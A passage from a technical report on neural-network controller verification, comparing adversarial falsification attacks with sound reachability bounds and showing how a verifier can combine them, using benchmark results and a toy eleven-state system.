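| Observations | A sensor error at every step, up to a limit | The controller fails if the sensors can produce these errors in this order |
| Dynamics | A disturbance at every step, up to a limit | The controller fails if the environment can produce these disturbances in this order |

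In the original eleven-state system, no start state in A leads to an accident, so an attack that chooses only the start state must fail. Suppose the reading can be off by up to 0.4. The controller goes right when the reading is below 4.7 or above 6.3. A run from 4 moves to 6. A single wrong reading of 6.4 there makes the controller go right to 8 and then to 10, which is unsafe.

Now suppose the readings are exact, but a gust can push the system one state further to the right. From 4 it may land on 7 instead of 6, and from there the controller moves it right to 9. If the disturbance can only shorten a move to the right by one state, every run remains safe, because the system never goes past 6.

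Neither accident shows that the undisturbed system is unsafe. Whether the system is safe under one of these threat models also does not determine whether it is safe under the other. For example, if readings are off by at most 0.2, the controller makes the same choices as before in states 0 to 6, so the system is safe with these errors, but a gust would still cause an accident. However, if the limits allow errors of zero, the permitted runs include the error-free ones. An accident that needs only a bad start state therefore also refutes safety under noise or disturbances, provided the start states are the same.

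### Attacks on the start state

Control engineers often want to know a system's region of attraction, the set of start states from which it will settle at its resting point. To estimate this region, Havens and colleagues took a ball of start states around the resting point and used an attack to find the one that ended up furthest from that point after a fixed number of steps. If that state ended up close enough, they tried a larger ball, and otherwise a smaller one.

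For a pole balanced on a cart, with runs of 200 steps, the estimated radius was 0.181 for a controller that received the state directly and 0.283 for one that used images. The balls with these radii both contained some start states from which the system does not settle. The attack may have missed these states, or 200 steps may have been too few to reveal them.

The method's advantage is that it can handle large systems. On a test system with a known region and no neural network, it handled 1,000 state variables in under four hours on a laptop, whereas sum-of-squares programming, which gives proofs, has difficulty with more than ten. Its estimates tended to be slightly too large, which is more dangerous than being too small.

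The attack may find a start state from which the system is still far from rest at step 200. This refutes only the claim that the system is close to rest by that step, since it may still settle later. An accident, however, conclusively refutes a claim of safety, because nothing later can undo it.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched without gradients for start states that lead to failure. Their main example is again a camera-based taxiing controller. They queried it in a flight simulator on a grid of over a million points, with 101 values for each of three variables, and then worked backward to compute which states lead off the runway. Many of the failures began near the sides of the runway with the aircraft pointing away from the centre line. In these cases the image shows little of the runway,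 and the network's estimate of the aircraft's position is wrong. Because the controller's output was sampled only at the grid points, the computed set is approximate and may contain safe states or miss unsafe ones.

### Searching backward from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, also worked backward but confirmed each failure with a concrete run. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers compressed a large table of advisories into 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Once a second, one of these networks selects either no turn or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

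The model was favourable to the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory instantly, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed, so neither sensor noise nor pilot delay could explain a failure.

The key step was to round the state to a grid before passing it to the network. All states in a grid cell then produce the same input, so one evaluation gives the network's advisory for the whole cell. The program starts from a small group of near-collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. The motion is linear for a given advisory, so the program can compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. It keeps the cells in which the network selects that advisory and repeats the process. It stops when no cells remain or when it reaches a start state, with the aircraft more than 60,760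 feet (about 18.5 km) apart.

Rounding changes the controller, so a run found this way is only a candidate. The program simulates the original networks from the same start state, without rounding. If the simulated run is safe, the program refines the grid and searches again.

The first grid divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups. The program usually found an unsafe run in less than a minute, and the original networks failed from the same start state. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the system turned it back.

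Random simulation would have found some failures, but not the ones the backward search found. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random runs for aircraft at the same altitude, and each batch contained about 17 unsafe runs on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07. In the same-altitude failures from random simulation, the controlled aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

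The search can also produce a proof. For speeds of the controlled aircraft between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it showed in about 32 minutes that the rounded system has no unsafe run. The proof does not cover the original networks, whose outputs may differ from the rounded system's near the edges of a cell. An operator could build the rounding into the real system, and the proof would then apply as far as the model is accurate, but the model checks for near collisions only once a second.

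### Persistent errors in one sensor

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) applied an attack and a sound method to the same controller, a small ReLU network that balances a pole on a cart. The attack could change the pole's measured angle at every step, up to a fixed limit. The comparison used linearised equations of motion.

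Their attack takes no gradient steps. In a linear system the effects of separate errors add up. If Φ(k) is the change in the pole's angle k steps after an error of one unit, the total effect at step n is

Φ(n)·e₀ + Φ(n − 1)·e₁ + … + Φ(0)·eₙ.

This sum is largest when every error has the maximum permitted size and the same sign as its factor. The attack replaces the network with a linear approximation, computes Φ for the loop, and gives each error the sign of its factor. The errors then push in time with the loop's own oscillation. This sequence may not be the worst for the real network, but the deviation it causes with the real network in the loop is one the system can actually reach.

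With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, a million steps of random errors moved the pole by at most 0.073 degrees, whereas the attack moved it by 0.44 degrees in 2,500 steps (50 seconds). Random errors rarely combine the way the attack's errors do, so even a very long random test gives a poor estimate of the worst case.

The sound method searches for an invariant set, which the system cannot leave while the errors stay within their limit. The program starts with an assumed range for the readings. It bounds the force the network can apply within that range, then uses the equations of motion to bound how far the readings can move in response. If the resulting range fits inside the assumed one, the readings can never leave the assumed range. If not, the program tries a larger range.

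For a permitted deviation of 0.7 degrees, this method certified errors 5.3 times as large as those certified by a standard method that uses only a limit on how steeply the network's output can change. The certified range includes the 0.07-degree errors used in the attack experiment, so the worst possible deviation for errors of that size lies between 0.44 and 0.7 degrees. For errors below about 0.014 degrees, the attack and the certificate gave practically the same answer, so both were close to exact. All these figures are for the linearised model.

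### The least noise that causes an accident

When the controller has a finite list of actions, a tree search can find the smallest observation error that leads to an accident. An error affects the run only by changing the controller's actions, so the real states depend only on the start state and the sequence of actions. The search builds a tree of these sequences. For each state and action, it uses a verifier for single decisions to find the smallest error that makes the controller choose that action. This error is zero for the action the controller would choose anyway.

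The search ranks each run by the largest error it requires at any step. It always extends the unfinished run with the smallest such error, so by the time it reaches an accident, it has already tried every run that requires only smaller errors.

In the eleven-state system, a run from 4 goes right to 6 without any error. Going left from 6 also needs no error, but going right needs an error just above 0.3. That move leads to 8, and the next leads to 10 with no further error. With errors below 0.3, the controller's choices in states 0 to 6 do not change and no run from A is unsafe. The same search therefore finds both an accident and an error limit below which accidents from A are impossible.

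The limit generally applies to one start state and a fixed number of steps. Without a maximum length, the search could follow a free run forever, such as the cycle through 4, 6 and 5. The search can also work backward from a given accident, and the limit then applies to that accident.

Tests on four systems (a cart-pole, a lunar lander, two aircraft in formation and ACAS Xu) showed that errors of less than 1% of a sensor's range can be enough, with a minimum of 0.63% for ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran's accidents required no error, but the tree search kept the aircraft's speeds fixed and tried only a sample of near collisions. An outer search over those near collisions did not reliably find the most vulnerable one, so it gives no guarantee for the system as a whole.

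The cart-pole tests also show how much an ordinary attack can miss. For the start state in question, the smallest error that could cause an accident within 15 steps was 1.6%. An attack that trains a second network to choose the errors began to succeed at 1.65% but did not succeed every time until 2.5%. Two gradient-based attacks never succeeded below 13%, so someone relying on them alone might have concluded that the controller tolerates errors of 10%.

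### Attacking a learned model of the system

Simulating a complex system can be slow, so recent work on falsification, the search for runs that violate a requirement, tries to simulate less. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a network to predict the state of the whole system from its start state, its inputs and the elapsed time. Attacks designed for image classifiers can then search for violations in a long run by targeting this single network, and the gradient no longer has to pass through hundreds of repeated steps.

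Training these networks took about 6 minutes to 4.3 hours, depending on the system. Because their predictions are imperfect, the program replays every candidate in the original simulator. If the replay is safe, the program excludes that candidate and searches again. Like the final check in a one-step attack, the replay rules out accidents that the network wrongly predicts but does not find those it misses, so even a proof that the learned network is safe would not cover the real system.

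In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) instead learn the equations of motion and optimise over the whole run. In their test system, a neural network controller keeps a magnet floating above a coil. The start state is fixed and the sensors are exact. The attack chooses the target position sent to the controller over time, within its permitted range. This is another threat model, in which every input is a legitimate command.

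Two of the three requirements state that the magnet must settle near its target within two seconds after straying from it. The method found violations of both in all ten trials, within four rounds of learning and attacking. The third requirement is more detailed and covers the first three seconds, and the method found violations of it in six trials. The successful attacks on the settling requirements changed the target so quickly that the magnet could not settle. Whether this is a serious fault depends on whether anyone would give such commands.

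Replaying the run is essential here too, because the optimiser uses a smooth approximation of the minimum over time. With 200 time points and Kötz and colleagues' settings, the approximation can be about 2.6 below the true minimum, so a run may appear to violate a requirement that it meets. In the example they plot, the predicted score was −2.13 and the real score was −2.01, so the violation was genuine.

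### Using bounds to guide the search

Sound bounds can shrink the search before an attack begins. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses them this way for controllers written as ordinary program code, with a neural network as the model of the physical system. A program with k branches can follow kᴴ paths in H steps. In this report the neural network is the controller, but the search grows in the same way when it chooses from a finite list of actions.

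RampoNN first computes the range of control values that each branch can produce. It then builds a tree of branch sequences and, for each sequence, computes bounds on a safety score that is positive when a run meets the requirement. If the lower bound is positive, every run that begins with this sequence is safe, and RampoNN discards the sequence and all its continuations. If the upper bound is negative, it marks the sequence as unsafe. Otherwise, it extends the sequence by another step. It passes any sequences still undecided at full length to S-TaLiRo, an existing program that searches for a concrete violation by repeated simulation.

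One test used an engine controller with four branches, which has about a million paths over ten steps. S-TaLiRo alone reached the three-hour limit without finding any violations deep in the tree. RampoNN found more violations than any other method tested, and across the experiments it cut the time to find them by up to 98.27%.

The gain depended on tight bounds. When Tsujio and colleagues modelled the physical system with ReLU networks, the bounds left almost every sequence uncertain, and the search again ran out of time. They therefore used neurons that compute polynomials, which are easier to bound. For a water tank, the bounds on the ReLU networks enclosed a set 4 to 220 times as large as the set observed by sampling, compared with 1.9 to 2.7 times for the polynomial networks.

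They also used the tool to repair an engine controller. It found a fault in the first version in 40 seconds. The correction introduced a new fault, which the tool found in about a minute. After 17 minutes, it had found no fault in the third version. S-TaLiRo can miss violations, so this result proves the third version safe for runs of the length tested only if the bounds alone ruled out every sequence.

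## How large is the gap between what attacks find and what sound bounds allow?

In any region, the true maximum of an action's margin lies between the highest margin an attack finds and a sound upper bound. If the two are far apart, the attack may have missed a higher margin or the bound may be loose, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

### One inequality, two errors

Let R be the region of states that satisfy the source, applicability and target conditions of a transition, and let

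- L be the highest margin at any state of R that the attack visited;
- M be the true maximum of the margin over R;
- U be the sound upper bound.

Then L ≤ M ≤ U, and the gap has two parts:

U − L = (M − L) + (U − M).

The first part is what the attack missed, and the second is what the bound added.

Only the signs of L and U matter for deciding whether the transition exists, so a wide gap doesn't necessarily prevent a decision. If L = 2, we can confirm the transition whether U is 2.1 or 50, but if L = −0.01 and U = 0.01, we can't decide either way.

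In the eleven-state system, x lies between 5 and 6 for the move right from B to B. If the attack starts at 5.5, where the gradient is 0, the search stalls and L is −0.8. Interval arithmetic gives U = 0.2. The true maximum is −0.3, so L is 0.5 too low and U is 0.5 too high, which gives a gap of 1.0.

If the second neuron is instead a copy of the first, then m(x) = 2 · ReLU(x − 5.5) − 0.8. The attack still stalls at −0.8, and the interval bound is still 0.2. But the margin at 6 is now 0.2, so the controller goes right from 6 to 8 and the transition exists. This time the whole gap is due to the attack. The verifier gets the same two numbers for both networks, although only one of them makes the move. To tell them apart, it needs an exact answer, or at least a better attack or a tighter bound.

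Integer variables add a third error, because many bounds also cover the real values between the integers. For the margin of "left" between 5 and 6 in the original system, even a perfect bound over the real numbers is 0.5 too high.

### Counting transitions and measuring sets

For a whole abstraction, a verifier can count the transitions that the attack confirmed, those that the bounds refuted and those that remain undecided. In the eleven-state system, the weak attack and the interval test together left two of the nine candidate transitions undecided.

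Computing these shares does not require an exact answer, but finding out why a transition is undecided does. In the example, one of the two undecided transitions was real and the attack had missed it, while the other was spurious. The shares also depend on the questions chosen, since adding easy ones lowers the undecided share without improving either method.

The natural measure of the gap for reachable sets is the size of the outer set divided by the size of the inner one. For the inner set {0, 2, 4, 5, 6} and the outer set {0, …, 8} of the eleven-state system, the ratio is 1.8. With real variables, one has to specify whether "size" means width or volume, because a 10% excess in the width of each of ten variables makes the volume 2.6 times as large. In the pole-balancing study of 2019, the attack reached 0.44 degrees and the certified bound was 0.7 degrees, so the ratio of widths is about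 1.6.

### Single decisions: the 2026 competition

The largest recent set of results for single decisions comes from the 2026 neural network verification competition. Each problem is to decide whether a region contains a counterexample, meaning an input with a forbidden output. On the main track's 3,373 problems, the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, found a counterexample in 1,182 (35%) and proved that none exists in 1,982 (59%). It gave no correct answer on the other 209 (6%).

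The results of one competition entry, SuperSimple, measure the two approximations separately. It first runs projected gradient steps to look for a counterexample. If that fails, it computes CROWN bounds without splitting the problem into cases, and it gives up if they are too loose. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, which is 85% and 27% of the totals for the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN. SuperSimple took part in only 17 sets of benchmarks and alpha-beta-CROWN in 24, so on the sets they share the percentages are at least as high. The totals don't show how much of the shortfall in proofs comes from the missing sets and how much from the lack of splitting.

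The 85% figure may still overstate how well attacks perform, because it leaves out counterexamples that no tool found. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported counterexample if it checks out. If no tool finds one, a mistaken proof counts as correct.

The shares from the competition also depend on how its questions were chosen. For one set of image classifiers, the proposers removed nearly all the easy questions by dropping images for which a gradient attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample or simple bounds gave a proof. For a power-grid set, the proposers adjusted the questions until a simple gradient attack failed. Another set is weighted towards questions that have counterexamples. These shares therefore don't carry over to a controller's transitions, which nobody has filtered in this way.

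One entrant, SobolBox, treated failed searches as proofs. It samples the region, improves the best points by optimisation, and reports that no counterexample exists if the range of outputs it has found excludes one. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited it with 204 of them and counted two incorrect results of any kind. As far as anyone knows, these answers were usually right, but mistakes are counted only if other tools expose them.

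Exact methods also leave gaps when they run out of time. Konstantin Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 (5%) undecided, even though the classifiers had been trained to be provably robust. The undecided share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. For the same images and the same permitted change to each pixel, a wider network classified slightly more of the original images correctly than a narrower one (85.4% against 83.5%) but had more than twice the share of undecided questions (14.3% against 6.6%).

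### Closed loops: decision trees

*VESPA* measures the gap for whole runs, though its controllers are decision trees. In one of its two systems, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and it must reach the goal within 200 steps. The researchers divided the start positions into 1,024 intervals for each of six trees, tried to prove every interval, and simulated 1,024 runs from each. The results for all 6,144 intervals were:

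| Outcome | Intervals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that every run reaches the goal | 3,407 | 55.5% |
| No proof, and a simulated run misses the goal | 2,698 | 43.9% |
| No proof, and no simulated run misses the goal | 39 | 0.6% |

98.6% of the 2,737 intervals without a proof contain a real failure. Only the remaining 39 could be false alarms, and some of those may contain failures that the simulation missed.

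The other system is a pole balanced on a cart. The researchers measured the excess from a single step, using 18,581 boxes from the verification of seven trees. They compared each computed successor box with the exact box, which is the smallest one containing all the exact successors. They estimated the exact box by dense sampling, which can miss its edges, so the true excess is at most the measured one. The median measured excess was between 0.001% and 0.02% of the exact width, depending on the variable.

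If an excess of 0.02% merely compounded, it would widen a box by only about 4% over 200 steps. But a box that reaches even slightly across one of the tree's thresholds is split in two, and the part on the far side continues under a different action, even if the system can never be there. The researchers tested the effect by taking the part of the start region that led to the first apparent violation and dividing it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box got past the step at which the original had failed, so the violation at that step was spurious.

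A neural controller would probably show a larger gap than the tree did in the cart-pole test. Each threshold in a tree tests a single variable, so the verifier can cut a box into pieces with one action each without adding error. All of the excess in that test came from the equations of motion. A neural network's boundaries between actions are usually slanted, and the bounds on its scores add further excess.

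The starting states in the valley were also easy to sample. The car always starts at rest, so only its starting position varies, and 1,024 simulated runs cover that short interval densely. With ten starting variables, the same number of runs would leave most of the region unexplored. The experiments used no gradient attacks, so the results give no evidence about them.

### Closed loops: neural controllers

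For neural controllers, the closest equivalent is another annual competition, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. It covers 12 systems, including a quadrotor, a docking spacecraft and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, some with several controllers or requirements. The networks have at most about a thousand neurons. Three of the four tools analysed the systems as specified, with the controller updating its action at fixed intervals:

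| Tool | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 3 |

The tools did not all attempt the same questions, and CORA's total includes one proof for a reduced start region.

The violations that the tools found were easy to find, and none took more than seven seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach simulated sampled runs, and JuliaReach picked a single start state, which in two cases was the corner where every variable has its highest value. These benchmarks may contain only obvious failures, but a rare one that no tool found would appear in the table as undecided.

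A proof by one tool can show why another tool's result was undecided. JuliaReach could not prove that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there, though simulations suggested that it does. It succeeded only for a start region 100 times narrower in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the volume. CORA proved the property for the full region in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes after dividing the region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach therefore failed on the full region because its bounds were too loose.

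The reverse happened with a double pendulum, where CORA could not decide whether one controller keeps it within its limits, but JuliaReach proved that it does by analysing 72 pieces of the start region. For the docking spacecraft, no tool has proved safety for the full start region or found a violation. Simulations suggest that it is safe, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the spacecraft's nonlinear speed limit.

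### Why attacks miss witnesses

A gradient search cannot move where the margin is flat, because the gradient there is zero. In the altered network above, both neurons are off below 5.5, so a search that starts anywhere from 5 to 5.5 stays where it is, although state 6 is a witness. Some networks are flat almost everywhere by design. For instance, the competition's traffic-sign classifiers reduce values inside the network to +1 or −1, using a function whose slope is zero on either side of the jump between them.

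Even with a useful gradient, an attack may reach only a local optimum. Li and colleagues note that this is typical of gradient descent, and they recommend using certified bounds to indicate how far the result may be from the best value. In the closed-loop cart-pole tests with sensor errors, two gradient attacks never succeeded with errors below 13%, although errors of 1.6% were enough for an attack to succeed.

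Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks that defeat attacks on single decisions. For many training examples, they chose a nearby input and trained the network to mislabel it, while also training the network to resist gradient attacks around those examples. These aims conflict because attacks found the planted input more easily when the wrong label won by a wide margin, so they trained for only a narrow one. They also trained on attack results from several recent rounds, because training on only the latest results tended to undo earlier corrections.

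They then discarded every planted counterexample that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 in 26 networks. The attacks' success rate on these is zero by construction, so it does not show how common such inputs are in ordinary networks. The remaining counterexamples do prove that such inputs can exist in networks that look robust under attack. The benchmark also exposed bugs in the verifiers alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. These bugs matter because L ≤ M ≤ U holds only if the program that computes U is correct.

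Witnesses can also occupy a tiny part of the region. For one of the cart-pole trees in *VESPA*, only 12 of 100 million random start states led to a violation within 200 steps. At that rate, only about one in 8,300 tests of 1,000 runs each would find a violation. The tree had a nearly perfect average score in the paper's test of 1,000 runs. A gradient might lead a search to such rare states from further away, but a tree has no gradient.

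With integer variables, the witnesses may be isolated points. One benchmark in the 2026 competition turns logic puzzles into ReLU networks. Each input stands for a statement that is true (1) or false (0), and a second output rejects every value in between. A gradient search moves through these intermediate values, where no solution exists, and must end exactly on one of up to 2¹⁰⁰ corners. Half of the 100 puzzles have a solution, and the proposer knows which, so the benchmark can reveal both missed solutions and false proofs. On this benchmark, SobolBox switches to searching over whole numbers and doesn't report proofs.

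### Why bounds are loose

Bounds become loose when the method that computes them ignores the dependence between two quantities, as interval arithmetic does with the two neurons of the eleven-state system. A verifier can also ignore the dependence between the state and the controller's action. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the controller applies u = −x/2, so that the next state is x + u = x/2. The exact range of the next state is [−0.5, 0.5]. A verifier that computes the range of u first and then adds the two ranges gets [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times as wide. After five steps, its range is 3⁵ = 243 times as wide as the exact one, and it keeps growing while the real state approaches 0.

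*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) found this error in an earlier analysis of the camera-based taxiing controller. That analysis bounded the steering angle for each cell of a grid and then combined the highest heading with the highest steering angle, whether or not they occur together. It also rounded the result outward to whole grid cells after every step, which added a second error.

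To address the first error, they attach the equations of motion to the network and bound the combination. To address the second, they join several copies of the combined network and analyse several steps at once, so the rounding happens less often. The old method converged to a set 175% larger than theirs. In a second system, an emergency brake that relies on larger images, the old method could not prove any state safe, while the new one could analyse the system. These results are for closed loops that use generated images in place of a real camera.

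The bounds also loosen as the region widens. When a neuron's input ranges from −r to r, the straight line that CROWN uses as an upper bound lies r/2 above the true output at zero. Halving the range halves this error, which is one reason splitting works. In the closed-loop competition, CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces to prove that a robot's standard controller avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal. It needed only 25 for a second controller, which was trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds for the first controller and 2 seconds for the second.

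How loose the bounds are depends on how a network is written as well as on what it computes. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's ReluSplitter, another source of questions for the 2026 competition, rewrites a network so that neurons that were always on or always off can be either. This makes the property harder to prove, but the new network gives the same output for every input, so the true maximum stays the same and any increase in the gap between M and U comes from the bounds alone.

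Errors also build up over time. In the closed-loop competition's cart-pole system, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so it makes 500 decisions. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that most tools fail because of this high frequency. CORA verified the system only after reducing the range of each of the four start variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. Analysing several steps at once, as Cai and colleagues do, avoids some of this build-up, but the combined network grows with every step and soon becomes too large for current verifiers.

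## How can attacks and sound bounds be combined in one verifier?

For each candidate transition, a verifier can run an attack, which can prove only that the transition exists, and a relaxed test, which can prove only that it doesn't. It can then save the exact test for the transitions that neither settles. If the abstraction still contains a path to an unsafe group, the verifier splits some of the groups and tries again.

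### Three tests for each transition

The verifier first checks whether the movement rules alone exclude the transition, because this takes little time. If they don't, it goes through three steps:

1. Attack the transition. If this yields a witness, record the transition as real and stop.
2. Run a relaxed test, such as an upper bound on the margin. If the test rejects the transition, discard it and stop.
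3. Run an exact test, or split the region into smaller pieces and repeat steps 1 and 2 on each piece. A witness in any piece confirms the transition. The verifier may discard the transition only after rejecting every piece.

If step 3 runs out of time, the verifier keeps the transition and marks it as undecided. Extra transitions can make the analysis less precise, but a safety proof that includes them is still sound.

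For the same reason, the verifier can postpone step 3. It can search the abstraction with every transition that survived step 2, and run exact tests only on undecided transitions that lie on a path to an unsafe group. If there is no such path, it can skip the exact tests.

### What the attack saves

Let a, r and E be the average times for the attack, the relaxed test and the exact test. Let s be the share of candidate transitions that exist, q the share of those that the attack finds, and u the share of the rest that the relaxed test rejects.

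Every candidate costs a. The attack confirms a share sq of the candidates, so the relaxed test runs on the remaining 1 − sq. It rejects a share (1 − s)u, and the exact test has to deal with what is left. The expected time per candidate is therefore

a + (1 − sq)r + (1 − sq − (1 − s)u)E.

In an example with invented numbers, a = 0.01, r = 1 and E = 100 seconds, with s = 0.6, q = 0.9 and u = 0.8. Of 100 candidates, 60 are real transitions, and the attack confirms 54 of them. The relaxed test runs on the other 46 candidates and rejects 32. The exact test runs on the remaining 14, which include 6 real transitions that the attack missed and 8 spurious ones. The average time is about 14.5 seconds per candidate. Without the attack, the exact test would run on 68 candidates and the average time would be 69 seconds.

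Subtracting one cost from the other shows that the attack saves sq(r + E) − a per candidate. It pays if

sq > a / (r + E).

With these numbers, one success in about 10,000 attacks would be enough. But there are several situations in which the attack saves little or loses time:

- Few candidates exist. A verifier may have to test many possible targets for each source group, so s could be far below 0.6. A cheap attack then loses little, but it also gains little.
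- The exact test is fast. In the 2022 experiments on policy predicate abstraction, the best exact variant took only slightly longer than the relaxed test alone. If r and E were both 0.05 seconds, an attack of 0.01 seconds would have to confirm more than 10% of all candidates.
- The attack uses too many restarts. With 10,000 restarts of 0.01 seconds each, a failed attack takes as long as the exact test.
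- The verifier doesn't run exact tests. The attack can then save only the relaxed test, which in the illustration comes to about half a second per candidate.

The formula also assumes that the exact test takes the same time on every candidate. Transitions with many witnesses are probably easy for both the attack and the solver. If the solver took only 10 seconds on each transition that the attack confirms, the attack would save about 6 seconds per candidate instead of 54.5.

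Nobody seems to have measured these shares for a controller's transitions. In the 2026 neural network verification competition, SuperSimple, which uses gradient steps and a single pass of bounds, settled about half as many questions as the winner, partly because it entered fewer sets of benchmarks. The two quick tests would probably still leave a lot of work for step 3.

### Refinement and witness splitting

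Even if the verifier decides every transition correctly, the abstraction can contain a spurious path to an unsafe group. Counterexample-guided refinement uses such a path to decide which groups to split. The 2023 program by Vinzent and colleagues starts with no predicates, so a single group contains every state. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Search for a path from a start group to an unsafe group. If there is none, the controller is safe.
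2. Ask a solver whether the path's actions can lead from a start state to an unsafe state if the network plays no part. If they can't, find the shortest part of the path that fails, add predicates that trace the failed condition back through it, and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, take the run that the solver found and evaluate the network on each state. If the network chooses every action in the run, the controller is unsafe. If it chooses a different action somewhere, add predicates that separate that state from others in its group, and return to step 1.

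In the eleven-state system, the path from A through B to U fails in step 2 because two moves right from A never reach 9. The failed condition, x ≥ 9 at the end of the path, corresponds to x ≥ 7 one move earlier and x ≥ 5 two moves earlier. The abstraction already has predicates for 5 and 9, so the new one is x ≥ 7, which splits B into {5, 6} and {7, 8}.

Witness splitting is part of step 3. Suppose again that A and B form one group, C = {0, …, 8}, and that the solver proposes the run 3, 5, 7, 9, but the network goes left at 5. The abstraction allowed a move right from C to C because of a witness elsewhere in the group, say 4. For each variable in which the two states differ, witness splitting adds a predicate with its boundary at the witness. Here the predicate is x > 4, which puts 4 and 5 into different groups. The program also adds the same condition one move earlier, x > 2, so that the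 abstraction separates the start states that lead past 4 from those that don't.

An alternative, concretization exclusion, separates 5 from every other state by adding x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 6. It was often faster on easy problems, but witness splitting solved three more of the harder ones.

An attack could help here by choosing a better witness. State 0 is also a witness for the move from C to C, but it would produce the predicate x > 0, which gives almost no information about where the controller's choice changes. An attack that starts at 5, where the network's choice differs from the path's, follows the gradient downward and reaches 4 in one step. The resulting split lies exactly at the boundary between the two choices. The published program instead uses whatever witness the solver returned when it tested the transition. A verifier that postpones exact tests has no witness for its undecided transitions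 and would have to find one before splitting this way.

Given enough time, the refinement always ends with a correct answer, because each round separates at least two states that shared a group and there are finitely many states. The program examines only one concrete run per round, so it may overlook a real unsafe run with the same actions but a different start state. Later rounds make up for this because the abstraction keeps getting finer.

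With witness splitting, the program proved 14 of 27 controllers safe and 6 unsafe, and reached no verdict on the other 7. The slowest proof took almost 12 hours. The search first expands the groups that differ from the unsafe condition in the fewest predicates. Without this ordering, the program solved seven fewer problems.

Better witnesses would affect only some of the rounds. The program needed 66 rounds for the largest 8-puzzle controller it proved safe, and 12 of them concerned the network's choices. The share was higher for the Transport problems, at 20 of 22 rounds in one case.

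Results also carry over from one round to the next. If no transition exists between two groups, none exists between any parts of them. After a split, a witness and its successor each lie in one of the new groups, so they confirm the transition between those groups without another search. Vinzent and colleagues found that reusing results saved time in 17 cases, though the savings were often small.

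### The eleven-state system proved safe

After the split, the groups are A, {5, 6}, {7, 8} and U. The verifier starts from A and tests each transition that the movement rules allow. The table uses the same interval bounds as before and the same weak attack, which checks only the highest possible source state.

| Move | Possible source states | Attack | Interval bound on m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
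| right, A to A | 0 to 2 | finds 2 | not needed | real |
| right, A to {5, 6} | 3, 4 | finds 4 | not needed | real |
| left, A to A | 1 to 4 | finds nothing | 0.7 to 3.7 | rejected |
| left, {5, 6} to A | 5 | finds 5 | not needed | real |
| left, {5, 6} to {5, 6} | 6 | finds 6 | not needed | real |
| right, {5, 6} to {7, 8} | 5, 6 | finds nothing | −0.8 to 0.2 | undecided |

The transition in the last row is a false alarm. If the verifier kept it, the abstraction would contain a path from A through {5, 6} and {7, 8} to U. The attack's failure doesn't justify discarding the transition, so the verifier splits {5, 6} into {5} and {6} in step 3. With a single state in each piece, the interval bound is exact and gives a margin of −0.3 for both. The controller never goes right from either state, so the transition does not exist.

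No other transition leaves A and {5, 6}, which together contain the states 0 to 6. The verifier never has to examine {7, 8} or U, and the controller is safe.

The split into {5} and {6} happened only inside the test, so the abstraction still treats {5, 6} as one group. A tighter relaxed test, such as one using linear bounds, would have rejected this move without the split. The earlier split of B also lets the attack find the witness at 6, which it missed before.

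### Attacks during branch and bound

Alpha-beta-CROWN already combines attacks and bounds in this order, though for one region at a time. In the usual pipeline for control problems, which Li and colleagues describe, it first runs projected gradient descent from a large batch of starting points. If it finds no violation, it computes bounds for the whole region in a single pass. If these are too loose, it splits the region and reuses the neuron ranges from the previous pass. While splitting, it also attacks the pieces, because a violation may be easier to find there. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive.

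To test a transition this way, one would use the program to try to prove that the region contains no witness. Any violation it found would be a candidate witness. But the program treats its inputs as real numbers and stops at the first violation. For a system with integer variables, the verifier would have to check the nearby integers and, if none is a witness, split the problem at the fractional value and continue.

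### Using an attack to simplify the exact problem

An attack can also be useful when it does not settle the question. *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues) presents Agrify, a program that searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. Agrify first runs a gradient attack. If the attack finds a mislabelled image in which no pixel has changed by more than d, the smallest change cannot exceed d, so the program needs to consider only images within that distance. In this smaller region, bounds show that more neurons are always on or always off. Only the remaining neurons require a yes-or-no variable in the exact problem, and the solver is usually faster when there are fewer of these variables.

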